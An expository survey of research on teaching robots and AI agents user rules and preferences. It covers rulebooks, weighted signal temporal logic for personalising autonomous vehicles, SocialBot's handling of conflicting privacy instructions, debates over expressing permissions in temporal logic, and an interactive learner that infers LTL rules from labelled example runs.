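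Chang and colleagues use rulebooks, which let a person express more than strict priorities or weights. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines a rulebook as a set of rules with a partial ranking. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If safety ranks highest, going to the shelter beats going to the hotel, because it adds lateness but reduces exposure. Putting all the rules at the same rank corresponds to using weights, and ranking every rule above or below every other gives strict priorities. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives avoiding collisions and using turn signals correctly as a clear case of strict priority. Two rules may also be incomparable, and a passenger who has no general view about safety and punctuality could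 leave them that way. Neither of the taxi's plans would then beat the other, and the taxi would have to choose on some other basis.

The owner of the vacuum robot has a harder problem, because her complaint involves three weights. She tells the robot it should have cleared up the glass and let her finish her call. With the phone norm still at 5, this requires 100c + 3.96 > D, where c is the cleaning weight and D is the damage weight. The robot could raise c from 1 to 3 or lower D from 200 to 90. Raising c makes it readier to interrupt her, because two steps of dirty floor would then outweigh an interrupted call, where it used to take six. Lowering D makes it readier to damage itself. Either repair would satisfy her complaint, though she would probably hate the higher cleaning weight.

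### Learning weights from comparisons

Most passengers can say which of two journeys they prefer, though few could say whether s/d should be 4 or 400. Several studies use signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL to measured quantities and clock time, to learn weights from such choices. STL also gives each run a score, called its robustness, for the margin by which it satisfies or violates a formula. If a car must always stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian, a run whose closest approach is 5 metres scores 3, and one that comes within 1 metre scores −1. When two rules are joined by "and", the run gets the lower of their two scores.

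The weighted version, WSTL, multiplies the scores of subrules and moments by positive weights before taking the lowest or highest. The program then searches for weights that give the preferred run in each pair a higher score. These weights adjust margins, unlike the vacuum robot's, which are used to add up violations.

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on eight people aged 25 to 35. The participants compared 50 pairs of simulated drives up to a stop sign and 50 pairs up to a crossing with a pedestrian on it. All the drives obeyed the traffic rules. For each person and scenario, the program tried 1,000 random sets of weights on 35 of the pairs and used the best set to predict the other 15 choices. The researchers repeated this with ten random splits of the pairs and compared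 the results with those of two standard methods that don't use a logical formula, a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine.

| Test | Weighted formula | Bradley-Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted choices, stop sign | 77.0% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Predicted choices, pedestrian crossing | 91.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Preferred the legal drive to an illegal one | 100% | 40% | 31% |

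The methods predicted people's choices about equally well. The large difference is in the last row. For that test, the researchers used one participant's answers about the stop sign and paired 100 illegal drives with legal ones. The standard methods had seen only legal drives in training. Adding 50 pairs with an illegal drive to their training data raised their results to 87% and 100%, but provided no guarantee for new pairs.

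The weighted formula's 100% follows from the mathematics. The researchers wrote the traffic rules themselves and kept them fixed. At the stop sign, the car must come to a complete stop and must not reverse. At the crossing, it must wait behind the line and keep below a speed limit until the pedestrian has gone. Legal drives have positive scores and illegal drives have negative ones, and multiplying by positive weights can't change the sign. A user can therefore influence only how the car stops. If she prefers an illegal rolling stop, no set of weights can match that answer, and the program chooses the weights that fit the most answers.

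The researchers acknowledge that 50 comparisons could be overwhelming. A follow-up, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024), limited the number to 12. The program starts with a random sample of weight settings, assigns them equal probabilities, and presents the pair of drives for which the user's answer should be most informative. It updates the probabilities after each answer and stops early if one setting reaches 99%. With simulated users, it needed a median of 10 questions in both test scenarios, compared with 25.5 and 24 when it picked questions at random.

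Eleven people then used a driving simulator to compare how professional racing drivers approached a pedestrian crossing and overtook another car. The researchers discarded one person's overtaking data, which left 21 cases. The learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used for learning and 79% of the answers to three further questions per case. Agreement on the further questions was 86% in the cases where the program had reached its 99% threshold. Those questions always compared the program's top-ranked drive with a lower-ranked one, so the results show that it can often find a drive people like. They are weaker evidence that it ranked the other drives correctly.

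The learned weights are hard for users to interpret. Karagulle and colleagues explain that when two subrules joined by "and" have equal scores, the one with the smaller weight determines the result, but if "not" precedes the pair, the one with the larger weight does. A passenger who saw a large weight next to "keep your distance" therefore couldn't conclude that the car gave distance higher priority, and would find it easier to compare the drives themselves.

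### Preferences that no weights can express

*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) replaced the random search with an exact method and tested it on a simulated robot that had to visit one of two regions and then reach a third without entering an unsafe area. The researchers made up five comparisons, with no human participants. When they flipped one comparison and learned the weights again, the robot took a different path but still obeyed the fixed rules. The new weights apply to the whole task, not just to situations like the one in the flipped comparison.

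Other corrections can't take effect. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula with two subrules joined by "and", and four runs that all satisfy it. The first run has a wide margin on one subrule and a narrow margin on the other, the fourth is the reverse, and the other two are in between. Four runs can be ranked in 24 ways, but adjusting the weights can produce only 7. Any weights that put the first run at the top put the fourth at the bottom, so the program can't represent a person who likes both extremes and dislikes compromises. Some of her answers will look like mistakes, however many comparisons she makes.

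Joining two copies of the same formula with "or" doesn't change which runs are legal, but it adds weights, and all 24 rankings become possible. Joining them with "and" adds just as many weights but doesn't help. The driving-simulator study had already added comfort rules to its formulas for this reason, choosing rules that any reasonable drive satisfies. Designers who choose between logically equivalent formulas therefore also choose which preferences a user can teach.

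No rewording lets a user rank an illegal run above a legal one. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that moved into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. If the fixed formula includes the lane rule, a passenger who approved of that manoeuvre couldn't teach it to the car. Her preferences can still affect the choice when every available run violates the formula, because weights can reorder illegal runs. If the taxi's fixed formula required both prompt delivery and immediate shelter, both of its plans in the hurricane would violate it, and the passenger's comparisons could help decide between them.

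## Privacy instructions that contradict earlier ones

The owner of the shopping robot couldn't get an exception for a watch she had already paid for, because "you may" could only delete a whole rule. SocialBot, a chat program for Microsoft Teams that Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus describe in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, treats a permission as a separate instruction. A user can contradict herself as often as she likes. The program keeps everything she has said and works out what she currently permits each time somebody asks about her.

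The main example is a user named Karli, who first says, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she says, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." Once she has children, she adds, "You must share my health conditions with my children." These medical examples only illustrate the logic, since the working program handles people's likes and dislikes in food, drink and academic subjects.

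SocialBot stores each instruction as a frame rather than a temporal-logic rule. A frame is a record with separate slots for context, behaviour and a verdict of obligatory, optional or impermissible. Frames are defeasible, meaning each one holds unless another defeats it. The only temporal information SocialBot stores is a time stamp on each instruction, so it can identify Karli's latest instruction but can't store a condition such as "not until I've told him myself".

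The program consults the frames just before it replies, to check what it is about to reveal. It therefore treats both "you must" and "you may" as permissions, and only an "impermissible" frame as a ban. SocialBot would tell Karli's children about her health if they asked, but would never raise the subject.

### Which instruction wins

Two instructions conflict directly if they cover the same behaviour, as when Karli permits and then bans sharing her records. They conflict indirectly if one behaviour is a special case of the other, as telling her husband about a prescription is a special case of sharing her medical records. In an intersecting conflict, the behaviours only partly overlap. "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband" conflict only over records that would upset him.

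SocialBot also needs a default for acts that Karli has never mentioned. Under prohibitive closure, it may not do anything she hasn't permitted. Under permissive closure, it may do anything she hasn't banned. Olson and colleagues recommend the prohibitive default for sensitive acts, including sharing personal information, and the permissive one for simple acts like walking or sitting. SocialBot uses the prohibitive default, so it needs a permission before it can reveal anything. Either of two things defeats that permission:

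- Karli later stated a ban at least as wide as the permission.
- Karli stated, at any time, a ban that covers the act in question but not everything the permission covers.

SocialBot may therefore reveal something only if a permission covers it and every ban covering it is older than that permission and at least as broad. The table applies this rule to Karli's instructions.

| Earlier instruction | Later instruction | What SocialBot may share |
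|---|---|---|
| None | You may tell my husband my prescriptions | Prescriptions, with her husband |
| Do not share my medical records | You may tell my husband my prescriptions | Prescriptions, with her husband |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | Do not share my medical records | Nothing |
| You may share my medical records | Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | All records, except prescriptions with her husband |
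| Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | You may share my medical records | All records, except prescriptions with her husband |
| You may share my medical records | Do not upset my husband | All records, unless sharing them upsets her husband |

When Karli permits something narrow after a wide ban, the permission makes an exception to the ban, because the ban is older and wider. The rest of the ban stays in force, as most people would expect. The same goes for her children if she mentions them after the ban.

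If Karli mentions her children before the ban, the ban is newer and wider, so it defeats the permission and they learn nothing. She may want this, perhaps because somebody at work has just found out about her illness. But she may have been thinking only of her colleagues and assumed that her children were exempt. SocialBot doesn't ask which she meant. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that a person's statement is only a guide to what she believes, because she may not have stated every exception.

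Suppose Karli bans SocialBot from telling her husband about her prescriptions, and a year later says it may share her medical records. The ban survives because it is narrower than the permission. In both cases a general instruction follows a specific one, yet the children's permission disappears and the husband's ban doesn't. Neither "the latest instruction wins" nor "the most specific instruction wins" would let Karli predict both results. She would do better to assume that SocialBot withholds information whenever her instructions leave doubt. This policy is sensible because nobody can take back a secret once it is shared, but under it, a broad permission never lifts a narrow ban.

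The ban on upsetting Karli's husband also takes precedence whichever instruction came first, because neither instruction covers everything the other does. But SocialBot can apply the ban only if it can prove that a particular disclosure would upset him. If it can't, the permission applies instead. The cautious default covers gaps in Karli's instructions but not gaps in the program's information, which Olson and colleagues assume is sufficient.

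SocialBot also compares only the behaviour slots of two instructions to determine which is wider. In the paper's frame for a permission about Karli's husband, the behaviour is telling some person about a prescription, and the context slot identifies that person as her husband. Suppose the program stores her ban on telling him in the same way, and she later says, "You may tell people about my prescriptions." The two behaviours are then identical, so the newer permission wins and her husband can find out. The ban would have survived if the program had put "husband" in the behaviour slot, but Karli has no reason to know that the slots exist.

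### What users do when the default is wrong

Nobody has tested Karli's examples on users, but a study of file permissions tested something similar. In *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) had 54 students in technical subjects do tasks on a simulated file server. Two groups of 18 used the same display, a grid of coloured squares that showed who could open what. For one group, the more specific rule took priority, or the ban did if neither rule was more specific. The other group used the Microsoft Windows method, in which a ban on a group of people overrides a permission for one member.

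| Task | Correct when the specific rule wins | Correct with the Windows method |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Charles's access when he joins a banned group | 56% | 6% |
| Let a group's ban override Kent's own access | 50% | 88% |
| Give Jana access despite a ban on one of her groups | 89% | 11% |

Charles and Kent present the same conflict as Karli's children, a narrow permission that meets a wider ban. The researchers told participants which outcome to aim for, so the results don't show which one people expect. They do show that many people fail to correct an outcome the default gets wrong, even when they can see it on screen, which Karli can't. Jana's task is more encouraging for SocialBot, because the solution was to add a specific permission on top of a wide ban, which SocialBot also allows. *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), the conference version of the study, concludes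 that the method for settling conflicts affects usability in ways that no interface can correct.

### A perfect score on synthetic dialogues

Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 dialogues they had constructed. In each, a user states two preferences and gives two instructions, and then somebody asks about the preferences. For example, Plato likes juice and soda. He forbids SocialBot to tell Socrates his drink preferences, then says that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say", because both instructions cover juice and the ban takes precedence.

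SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly, which is good evidence that it can parse sentences of this kind and that it applies the rules as its designers intended. The result provides hardly any evidence about real users, because the researchers also wrote the correct answers, and users may mean something else. For example, Plato might have meant his second instruction to include Socrates. The significance test compares SocialBot with a program that picks at random from five answers, which would get everything right with a probability of (1/5)¹⁵³⁶. A comparison with a simpler rule, such as always obeying the latest instruction, would have been more useful. Olson and colleagues call their evaluation "quite limited" and are collecting conversations with real users.

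A correct refusal can also reveal information. SocialBot looks up the preference before it checks whether it may share it. If it finds nothing, it replies "I don't know", and if it finds something it may not share, it replies "Sorry I can't say". Anyone who knows this can tell from the refusal that SocialBot found something. This hardly matters for likes and dislikes, but a husband who asked whether Karli was taking any medication would learn from the refusal that she was.

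### Keeping instructions or editing them

Many systems resolve conflicts by rewriting or deleting stored norms. Olson and colleagues prefer to keep them all, because the program then has no edits to keep track of. This is easier for Karli too. She doesn't have to find the rule she is changing or repeat its wording, and she can make an exception to part of it. But old bans also stay in the store, and they can affect later permissions in ways that the test couldn't reveal, as each test dialogue had only two instructions. Suppose Karli gives four:

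1. Do not share my medical records.
2. Do not tell my husband anything about me.
3. You may share my prescriptions.
4. You may tell my husband anything about me.

Karli's husband then asks about her prescriptions. She would probably expect SocialBot to answer, since she has cancelled the ban on telling him things and lifted the ban on sharing prescriptions, but it has to refuse. The permission to share prescriptions fails because the ban about her husband covers this act and does not cover everything the permission covers. The permission to tell him anything fails in the same way against the ban on medical records. The cancelled ban about her husband still counts because the rules depend only on whether she ever stated it. A system that edited its rules would have deleted that ban and answered him.

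The permissive default would give the opposite result here. Under that default, a later permission no wider than a ban overrides it, but only for the acts the permission covers. The paper's wording omits this limit, without which one exception for her husband could lift the entire ban on her records. Each of Karli's bans has such a permission, so SocialBot could answer. Olson and colleagues say that their theorems hold under both defaults once a user has given some instruction. That is true of the pairs of instructions in the theorems, but not of these four instructions.

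Karli can get the result she wants by specifically permitting SocialBot to tell her husband about her prescriptions, since that permission would be newer and narrower than both bans. However, she can't withdraw an instruction. If she regrets the ban that stopped SocialBot from sharing information with her children, she has to permit those disclosures again, even though her original permission is still stored. If she could withdraw the ban, the original permission would take effect again immediately, which would be impossible if the system had deleted it.

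### Can temporal logic express a permission?

SocialBot can treat a permission as an exception because one frame can defeat another. LTL has no such mechanism, since a run must satisfy every formula in a set to satisfy the set. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL might not suit real-life norms because it misrepresents permissions, and with them violations that somebody can make good. The example is a fictional privacy act, based on Australian law:

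- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

An agency without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread, which makes up for collecting it. But the agency never had permission to collect personal information, so it still broke the law by collecting medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed.

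To translate the act into LTL, Governatori writes a prohibition on A as G¬A, "A never happens". Deontic logic usually defines a permission as the absence of a prohibition, and the negation of G¬A is F A. "May collect" therefore turns into "will collect at some point". Let C be a court order, A collecting personal information, B destroying it and D collecting medical information. The translation has four formulas:

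- ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B): without an order, either A never happens, or it happens and B follows. The symbol ⊗ is an extra operator for violations that can be made good.
- C → F A: with an order, A happens at some point.
- G¬A → G¬D: if A never happens, neither does D.
- F A → F D: if A happens at some point, so does D.

The agency's run satisfies all four, so the translation wrongly clears it. The translation also fails in simpler cases, as the table shows.

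| Run | Under the act | Under the four formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Has an order, collects nothing | Legal | Violation, because A never happens |
| No order, collects personal information and destroys it | Made good | Violation, because D never happens |
| No order, collects both, destroys the personal information | Illegal | No violation |

An agency that doesn't use its court order breaks the formulas, and one that has illegally collected personal information can satisfy them only by collecting medical information as well. The fault is in reading "may" as "will at some point". Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, make this reply, and sort every possible run with three ordinary LTL formulas:

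- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)). At every step there is an order, or nobody collects anything.
- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D). Somebody collects personal information without an order, but always destroys it later, and nobody collects medical information without an order.
- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))). At some step without an order, somebody collects medical information, or collects personal information and never destroys it.

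The agency's run correctly falls under the last formula. Alechina and colleagues add that a realistic version would set a deadline for destroying the data, since F B lets the agency postpone this indefinitely. They repeat the reply in a survey in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), and suggest a small sanction for weakly compliant runs.

Governatori had already conceded that the example defeats only one translation, not LTL itself. The paper's answer to any better translation is that people would have to work out which runs are legal before they could write it, which would make checking those runs pointless. This is too strong, because people can also use the three formulas to check runs that nobody had in mind when writing them. The objection is stronger when somebody wants to change the law. Suppose a person's consent also makes it legal to collect her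 personal information. With defeasible rules, a legislator adds one permission, and permission to collect medical information follows from it. The LTL formulas don't record that the second permission depends on the first. They mention court orders wherever either permission matters, so an editor has to change all three formulas.

SocialBot would have trouble with this act too. A frame's context can list only plain facts, but "has permission to collect personal information" is a conclusion the program draws from other frames. Frames also have no slot for making up for a violation.

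Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni show in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that each side is partly right. They prove that no LTL operator can mean "it is obligatory that". Suppose one did, so that a formula using it held on exactly the runs that comply with the obligation. The formula's negation would mean that there is no such obligation, which amounts to a permission. No run can violate a permission, so every run would satisfy the negation. Runs that comply with the obligation would then satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is a contradiction.

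LTL can still describe the compliant runs, with exceptions written into the conditions. Neufeld and colleagues generate these descriptions automatically from defeasible rules. Their program checks every combination of facts, finds those in which some obligation is unmet, and writes an LTL formula that requires the agent to avoid them. Twenty facts give 1,048,576 combinations, but the program needs to check them only once, before training. A person could then dispute the defeasible rules and have the program rewrite the LTL.

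This works less well for violations that can be compensated for. In one test, a merchant in a computer game must avoid dangerous areas, but if it enters one, it must hand its goods to the bandits there. Under a formula for full compliance, the merchant stays at home because every route out passes through a dangerous area. Under a formula for weak compliance, its most profitable route runs through both dangerous areas, as if handing over its goods made entering them acceptable. Neufeld and colleagues hope to train agents that aim for full compliance and accept weak compliance only when necessary, much as the shopping robot's planner ranks its rules.

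Governatori, who still works with defeasible rules, co-authored *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid. The arm must keep the cube out of the centre square unless a sign is green, and must push the cube out if it enters illegally. During each of 400 runs, the researchers added a new rule and turned the sign white. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 runs, and in 112 of those it had been there legally until the change. The arm got the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152.

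The logic handled the withdrawn permission, but the robot's perception was less reliable. In a separate set of runs without the new rule, the version of the robot that treated the law as binding concluded 129 times that it had to push the cube out of the centre, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there.

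## A delivery robot that asks about example runs

A service robot picks up a parcel, picks up a second one, and then makes a delivery. Its owner wants it to deliver each parcel before it collects the next. She can see that this run was wrong, but she couldn't write the rule that forbids it, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). The rule requires a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between. She might not recognise it if she saw it, either. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formulas would keep a simulated agent safe and let it finish its task. The participants' answers were right only 45% of the time on average, and they tended to approve faulty formulas.

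Roy and Huang therefore built a learner that shows the owner example runs and asks only whether each one is acceptable. She never has to read a formula or invent an example. If she can, she also answers a few questions in ordinary language about what is going wrong. The learner learns a new rule from scratch instead of repairing the robot's old one, so she has to reteach even the parts the robot had right.

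### From labels to a formula

The learner works with LTLf and measures a formula by the number of operators and facts in it, counting ¬pickup as one fact. The owner's rule has size 7. The learner goes through these steps:

1. The owner labels a few starting runs as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists all the formulas up to a small size that fit her labels. The smallest becomes its hypothesis.
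3. It picks another formula from the list, called a rival, and searches for a distinguishing trace, a run on which the two disagree.
4. If no such run exists, the rival is the same rule in different symbols, and the program drops it without asking anything.
5. If there is one, the owner labels it. Either answer refutes one of the two formulas. If it refutes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place. The program also deletes every other formula on the list that disagrees with her answer.
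6. When nothing left on the list differs from the hypothesis on any run, the program adds the formulas of the next size and continues, up to a fixed limit.

In Roy and Huang's example, the owner first accepts the run {pickup}; {deliver} and rejects {pickup, deliver}, where both events happen at the same step. The shortest formula that fits these two labels is ¬deliver, which rules out only a delivery at the first step. Suppose the list has four formulas: ¬deliver, "a delivery one step after each pickup", "a delivery at some step after each pickup", and the rule she wants.

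| Run | Her answer | ¬deliver | G(pickup → X deliver) | G(pickup → F X deliver) | G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {pickup}; {deliver} | acceptable | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| {pickup, deliver} | unacceptable | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| {pickup}; { }; {deliver} | acceptable | satisfied | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver} | unacceptable | satisfied | violated | satisfied | violated |

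Her answer about the third run, in which the robot spends a step on the way, removes the second formula. Her answer about the fourth removes two more and leaves only her rule. In Roy and Huang's example, the fourth run also decided between the hypothesis at that point, G(pickup → F X deliver), and the owner's rule.

To find a distinguishing trace, the program first tries all runs up to a certain length, at most 5,000 of them. If none separates the two formulas, it builds longer runs step by step, and after each step it rewrites both formulas as what the rest of the run must satisfy. With the same hypothesis and rival, after one pickup the owner's rule requires that no further pickup happen before a delivery. A second pickup violates this, so her rule becomes "false", while the hypothesis still needs only a later delivery. A delivery at the third step satisfies the hypothesis, so the run of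 two pickups and a delivery separates the two formulas. Because the program tries shorter runs first, the owner gets the shortest run that does so.

The real list has many more than four items, so the example took 16 labels, including the two starting ones, with the help of one hint in ordinary language. Without the hint, it took 20.

### What earlier learners asked for

An earlier program, described in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019), proposes a complete formula, and a teacher must confirm that it is equivalent to the intended one or supply a counterexample. In the tests, the teacher was another program, and each of six simple formulas took between 5 and 11 counterexamples to learn. An owner who could do the teacher's job would have little need for the program. *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance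 Queries* (2022) notes that little work had yet been done on learning temporal formulas by asking questions.

Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, already had the user judge runs instead of formulas. A user of their program, LtlTalk, types "take one red item from (7,4)" and steers a simulated robot to that square to show what she means. LtlTalk assumes that she did no more than necessary, so it treats every shortened version of her run as a failure. It then proposes a few formulas that fit. The robot might have to pick up one red item there, one item of any colour, every red item, or every red item after crossing a wet tile. LtlTalk shows her the robot taking a green triangle, which she rejects, and then taking one of two red items without crossing a wet tile, which she accepts. Only the first formula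 is left. Most test tasks took fewer than four of these questions and under 20 seconds.

LtlTalk also generalizes from what it has learned. After the lesson about the red item, it can interpret "take every triangle item from (4,0)" without further teaching. The same mechanism also makes it accept nonsense, such as an order to bring "three yellow red" from the kitchen. Its main weakness is that it considers only a limited number of formulas. If the right one isn't among them, the user's answers can't recover it. Roy and Huang avoid this by keeping every formula up to the size limit.

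A third approach is to ask about the user's words. In *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022) describe DialogueSTL, which translates a user's request into signal temporal logic. Requests in ordinary language are often ambiguous, so the program asks the user to clarify hers and uses a few demonstrations to help choose a formula. They report high accuracy after a few demonstrations and interactions, but with an "oracle user", an idealised stand-in for a real one. More recently, in *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues used large language models to combine demonstrations with descriptions. Their method learns a state machine instead of a formula, and Camacho and McIlraith warn that state machines are often too large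 for people to understand.

### When the learner is sure to find the rule

Roy and Huang prove that their learner identifies the owner's rule if the rule is within the size limit, the search finds a run that distinguishes two formulas whenever one exists, the program compares its hypothesis with every rival, and every label is correct. Two formulas belong to the same group if no run distinguishes them. With k groups, the learner asks at most k − 1 questions after the starting runs and ends with a formula equivalent to the owner's.

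Each question separates two groups, so each answer removes at least one of them. Correct answers never remove the group that contains the owner's rule. The program stops only when one group is left, so that group must contain her rule.

The limit of k − 1 could be in the millions, but in practice one answer removes many groups. If every answer halved the list, 23 answers would be enough for the 5.1 million formulas in the largest searches. The tests came close to this. Roy and Huang used 36 target rules and ran the learner five times on each. The table gives the results for the 20 rules where the program could show any sequence of three facts. The labels include those for ten random starting runs.

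| Size of the target rule | Average labels | Range | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 10–13 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 10–13 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 10–20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 18.6 | 14–22 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 20.9 | 13–32 | 7.94 |

The other 16 rules applied in simulated worlds: an office, a taxi service, and two small grids with a key and a locked door. The program showed only runs that could happen in those worlds. It found the right rule in all 180 trials. On average, it needed 16.2 labels for the first set of rules and 12.5 in the simulated worlds.

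Roy and Huang also tried a version that stops once three rivals in a row turn out to be no different from the hypothesis, and it did worse than comparing every rival. When it compared the smallest formulas first, it found the rule in 92 of 100 runs in the first set and 40 of 80 in the simulated worlds. When it started with the rivals that behaved most like the hypothesis, it found the rule in only 64 runs in the first set, because the most similar rivals were often the same rule written in other symbols. Comparing every rival required at most 3.8 extra labels from the user on average. The computer did most of the extra work, and in the simulated worlds it dropped about 300 equivalent formulas per run without asking the user.

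In a simulated world, however, "the right rule" means one that agrees with the target on every run possible there. In the taxi world, "the passenger eventually arrives" and "the passenger is in the taxi and later arrives" count as the same rule, because nobody can arrive without getting in first. If a second taxi joined the service, a passenger could arrive without riding in the first, and the two rules would disagree about that run. The program might then have kept the rule its owner didn't mean, because her correction covered only the kinds of run that were possible when she made it.

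### Sixty random tests

A program that doesn't compare every rival formula can check its result by sampling. It fixes its final formula, draws P fresh runs at random, and asks the owner to label them. If the formula misclassifies more than a fraction ln(1/δ)/P of such runs, the owner's labels will reveal at least one error with probability at least 1 − δ. For 60 runs and δ = 0.05, that fraction is ln(20)/60, or about 5%.

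To see why, suppose a formula misjudges a share ε of the runs. It agrees with the owner on all P tests with probability (1 − ε)ᴾ, which is at most e^(−εP). Setting this upper limit equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. For example, a formula that misjudges 5% of runs passes all 60 tests with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

Sixty labels are nearly four times as many as the owner needed to teach the rule, and lowering the bound to 1% takes 300. The bound also applies only to runs drawn in the same way as the tests. Roy and Huang tried the check on the wrong formulas that the three-rival version had produced. Sixty tests exposed all 44 from the first set of rules but only 3 of the 135 from the simulated worlds, and 300 tests exposed 21 of those 135. Runs in these worlds came from an agent that moved at random and rarely got into a situation where the wrong formula mattered. The formulas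 that the tests missed misjudged an estimated 0.2% of random runs at most, so the bound held. But a working robot plans towards whatever its rule permits, so it may find a loophole that random movement almost never reaches.

### Helpful hints and harmful ones

A label marks a run as unacceptable but doesn't give the reason. Roy and Huang therefore let the program ask questions in ordinary language at two levels. It first asks questions about the kind of problem, which the owner answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". After a "yes", it asks a second question for details.

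| Problem | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted event | Does something happen that shouldn't? | Which event, and when? |
| Missing event | Is something missing? | What, and when should it happen? |
| Wrong order | Do events come in the wrong order? | Which events, and what is the right order? |
| Unfinished task | Does a task remain unfinished? | Which one, and what would complete it? |
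| Repetition | Does something happen too often or too rarely? | Which event, and how should that change? |

Each first-level answer points to a family of formulas. "Something is missing" suggests formulas such as F a ("a happens at some point") or G(b → F a) ("a follows whenever b happens"). A second-level answer becomes a formula that every acceptable run should satisfy. In the delivery example, the owner says that a delivery should come after a pickup, which gives G(pickup → F deliver). Her rule implies this formula but is stricter, since the formula would allow the robot to collect five parcels before delivering anything.

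The program can use a first-level hint to rank the rivals, comparing those most like the suggested family first. It can also use a hint of either level to prune, searching only the formulas that fit the hint and widening the search only if none of them fits the labels. Correct first-level hints hardly changed the number of labels when the program used them for ranking. When it used them for pruning, the average number of labels fell from 16.2 to 14.6 in the first set of rules and from 12.5 to 10.5 in the simulated worlds. Second-level hints, which the program used only for pruning, saved about two labels on the rules that had them.

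Roy and Huang then supplied wrong hints. With ranking, the learner still found the rule in all 180 runs, and the average number of labels changed by at most 3%. With pruning, it found the rule in 74 of 100 runs in the first set and 43 of 80 in the simulated worlds when the first-level hints were wrong, and in 58 of 100 when the second-level hints were wrong. Some of these failures are only technical. In one, the learner returned a formula that differed from the target only on an example run with no steps.

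Suppose the owner carelessly answers that a delivery should come right after each pickup, although she doesn't mind if the robot takes a few steps to get there. The hint becomes G(pickup → X deliver). A pruning program then considers only formulas that reject every short run the hint rejects, including {pickup}; { }; {deliver}. She would accept that run, and her answer would reveal the mistake. But the program asks only about runs on which two of its remaining formulas disagree, and they all reject this one, so it never asks her about it. Starting from the two labels in the example, the program would settle on her hint as the rule, and the robot would have to make every delivery one step after the pickup.

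With ranking, the correct rule stays on the list, and the program eventually compares it with the hypothesis. Random tests at the end could also catch the mistake, because they don't depend on disagreement between formulas. Slightly wrong hints are probably more dangerous for pruning than badly wrong ones. A badly wrong hint is likely to contradict a starting label, which leaves no formula that fits and makes the program widen its search. Roy and Huang made their test hard by choosing second-level hints that were as close to correct as possible. Even so, saving about two labels seems a small benefit compared with the risk of losing the correct rule.

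The risk would be greater in practice, because a person or program has to translate the owner's words into a formula. Roy and Huang suggest using a large language model for this, but they assumed a correct translation instead of testing one. If the translation is wrong, a pruning program gets a wrong hint even when the owner's answer is right.

### What one mistaken label does

The proof that the learner finds the rule requires every label to be correct. The labels in the tests were always correct because a program that knew the target formula played the owner. A real owner might watch {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver}, fail to notice the second parcel, and accept the run. The learner would then delete her rule and every equivalent formula. It would also never ask about that run again, since all the remaining formulas accept it. It could end with G(pickup → F X deliver), which fits all her labels,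 and nothing in the result would reveal the error.

Small error rates can cause this. If an owner mislabels 5% of runs at random, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 labels is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. The random tests wouldn't help her much, because at the same error rate a correct formula would fail a 60-test check 95% of the time. Two people who share the labelling but disagree about parcels would cause similar trouble, because each would consider at least one label wrong. Roy and Huang leave mistaken labels and a study with human users to future work.

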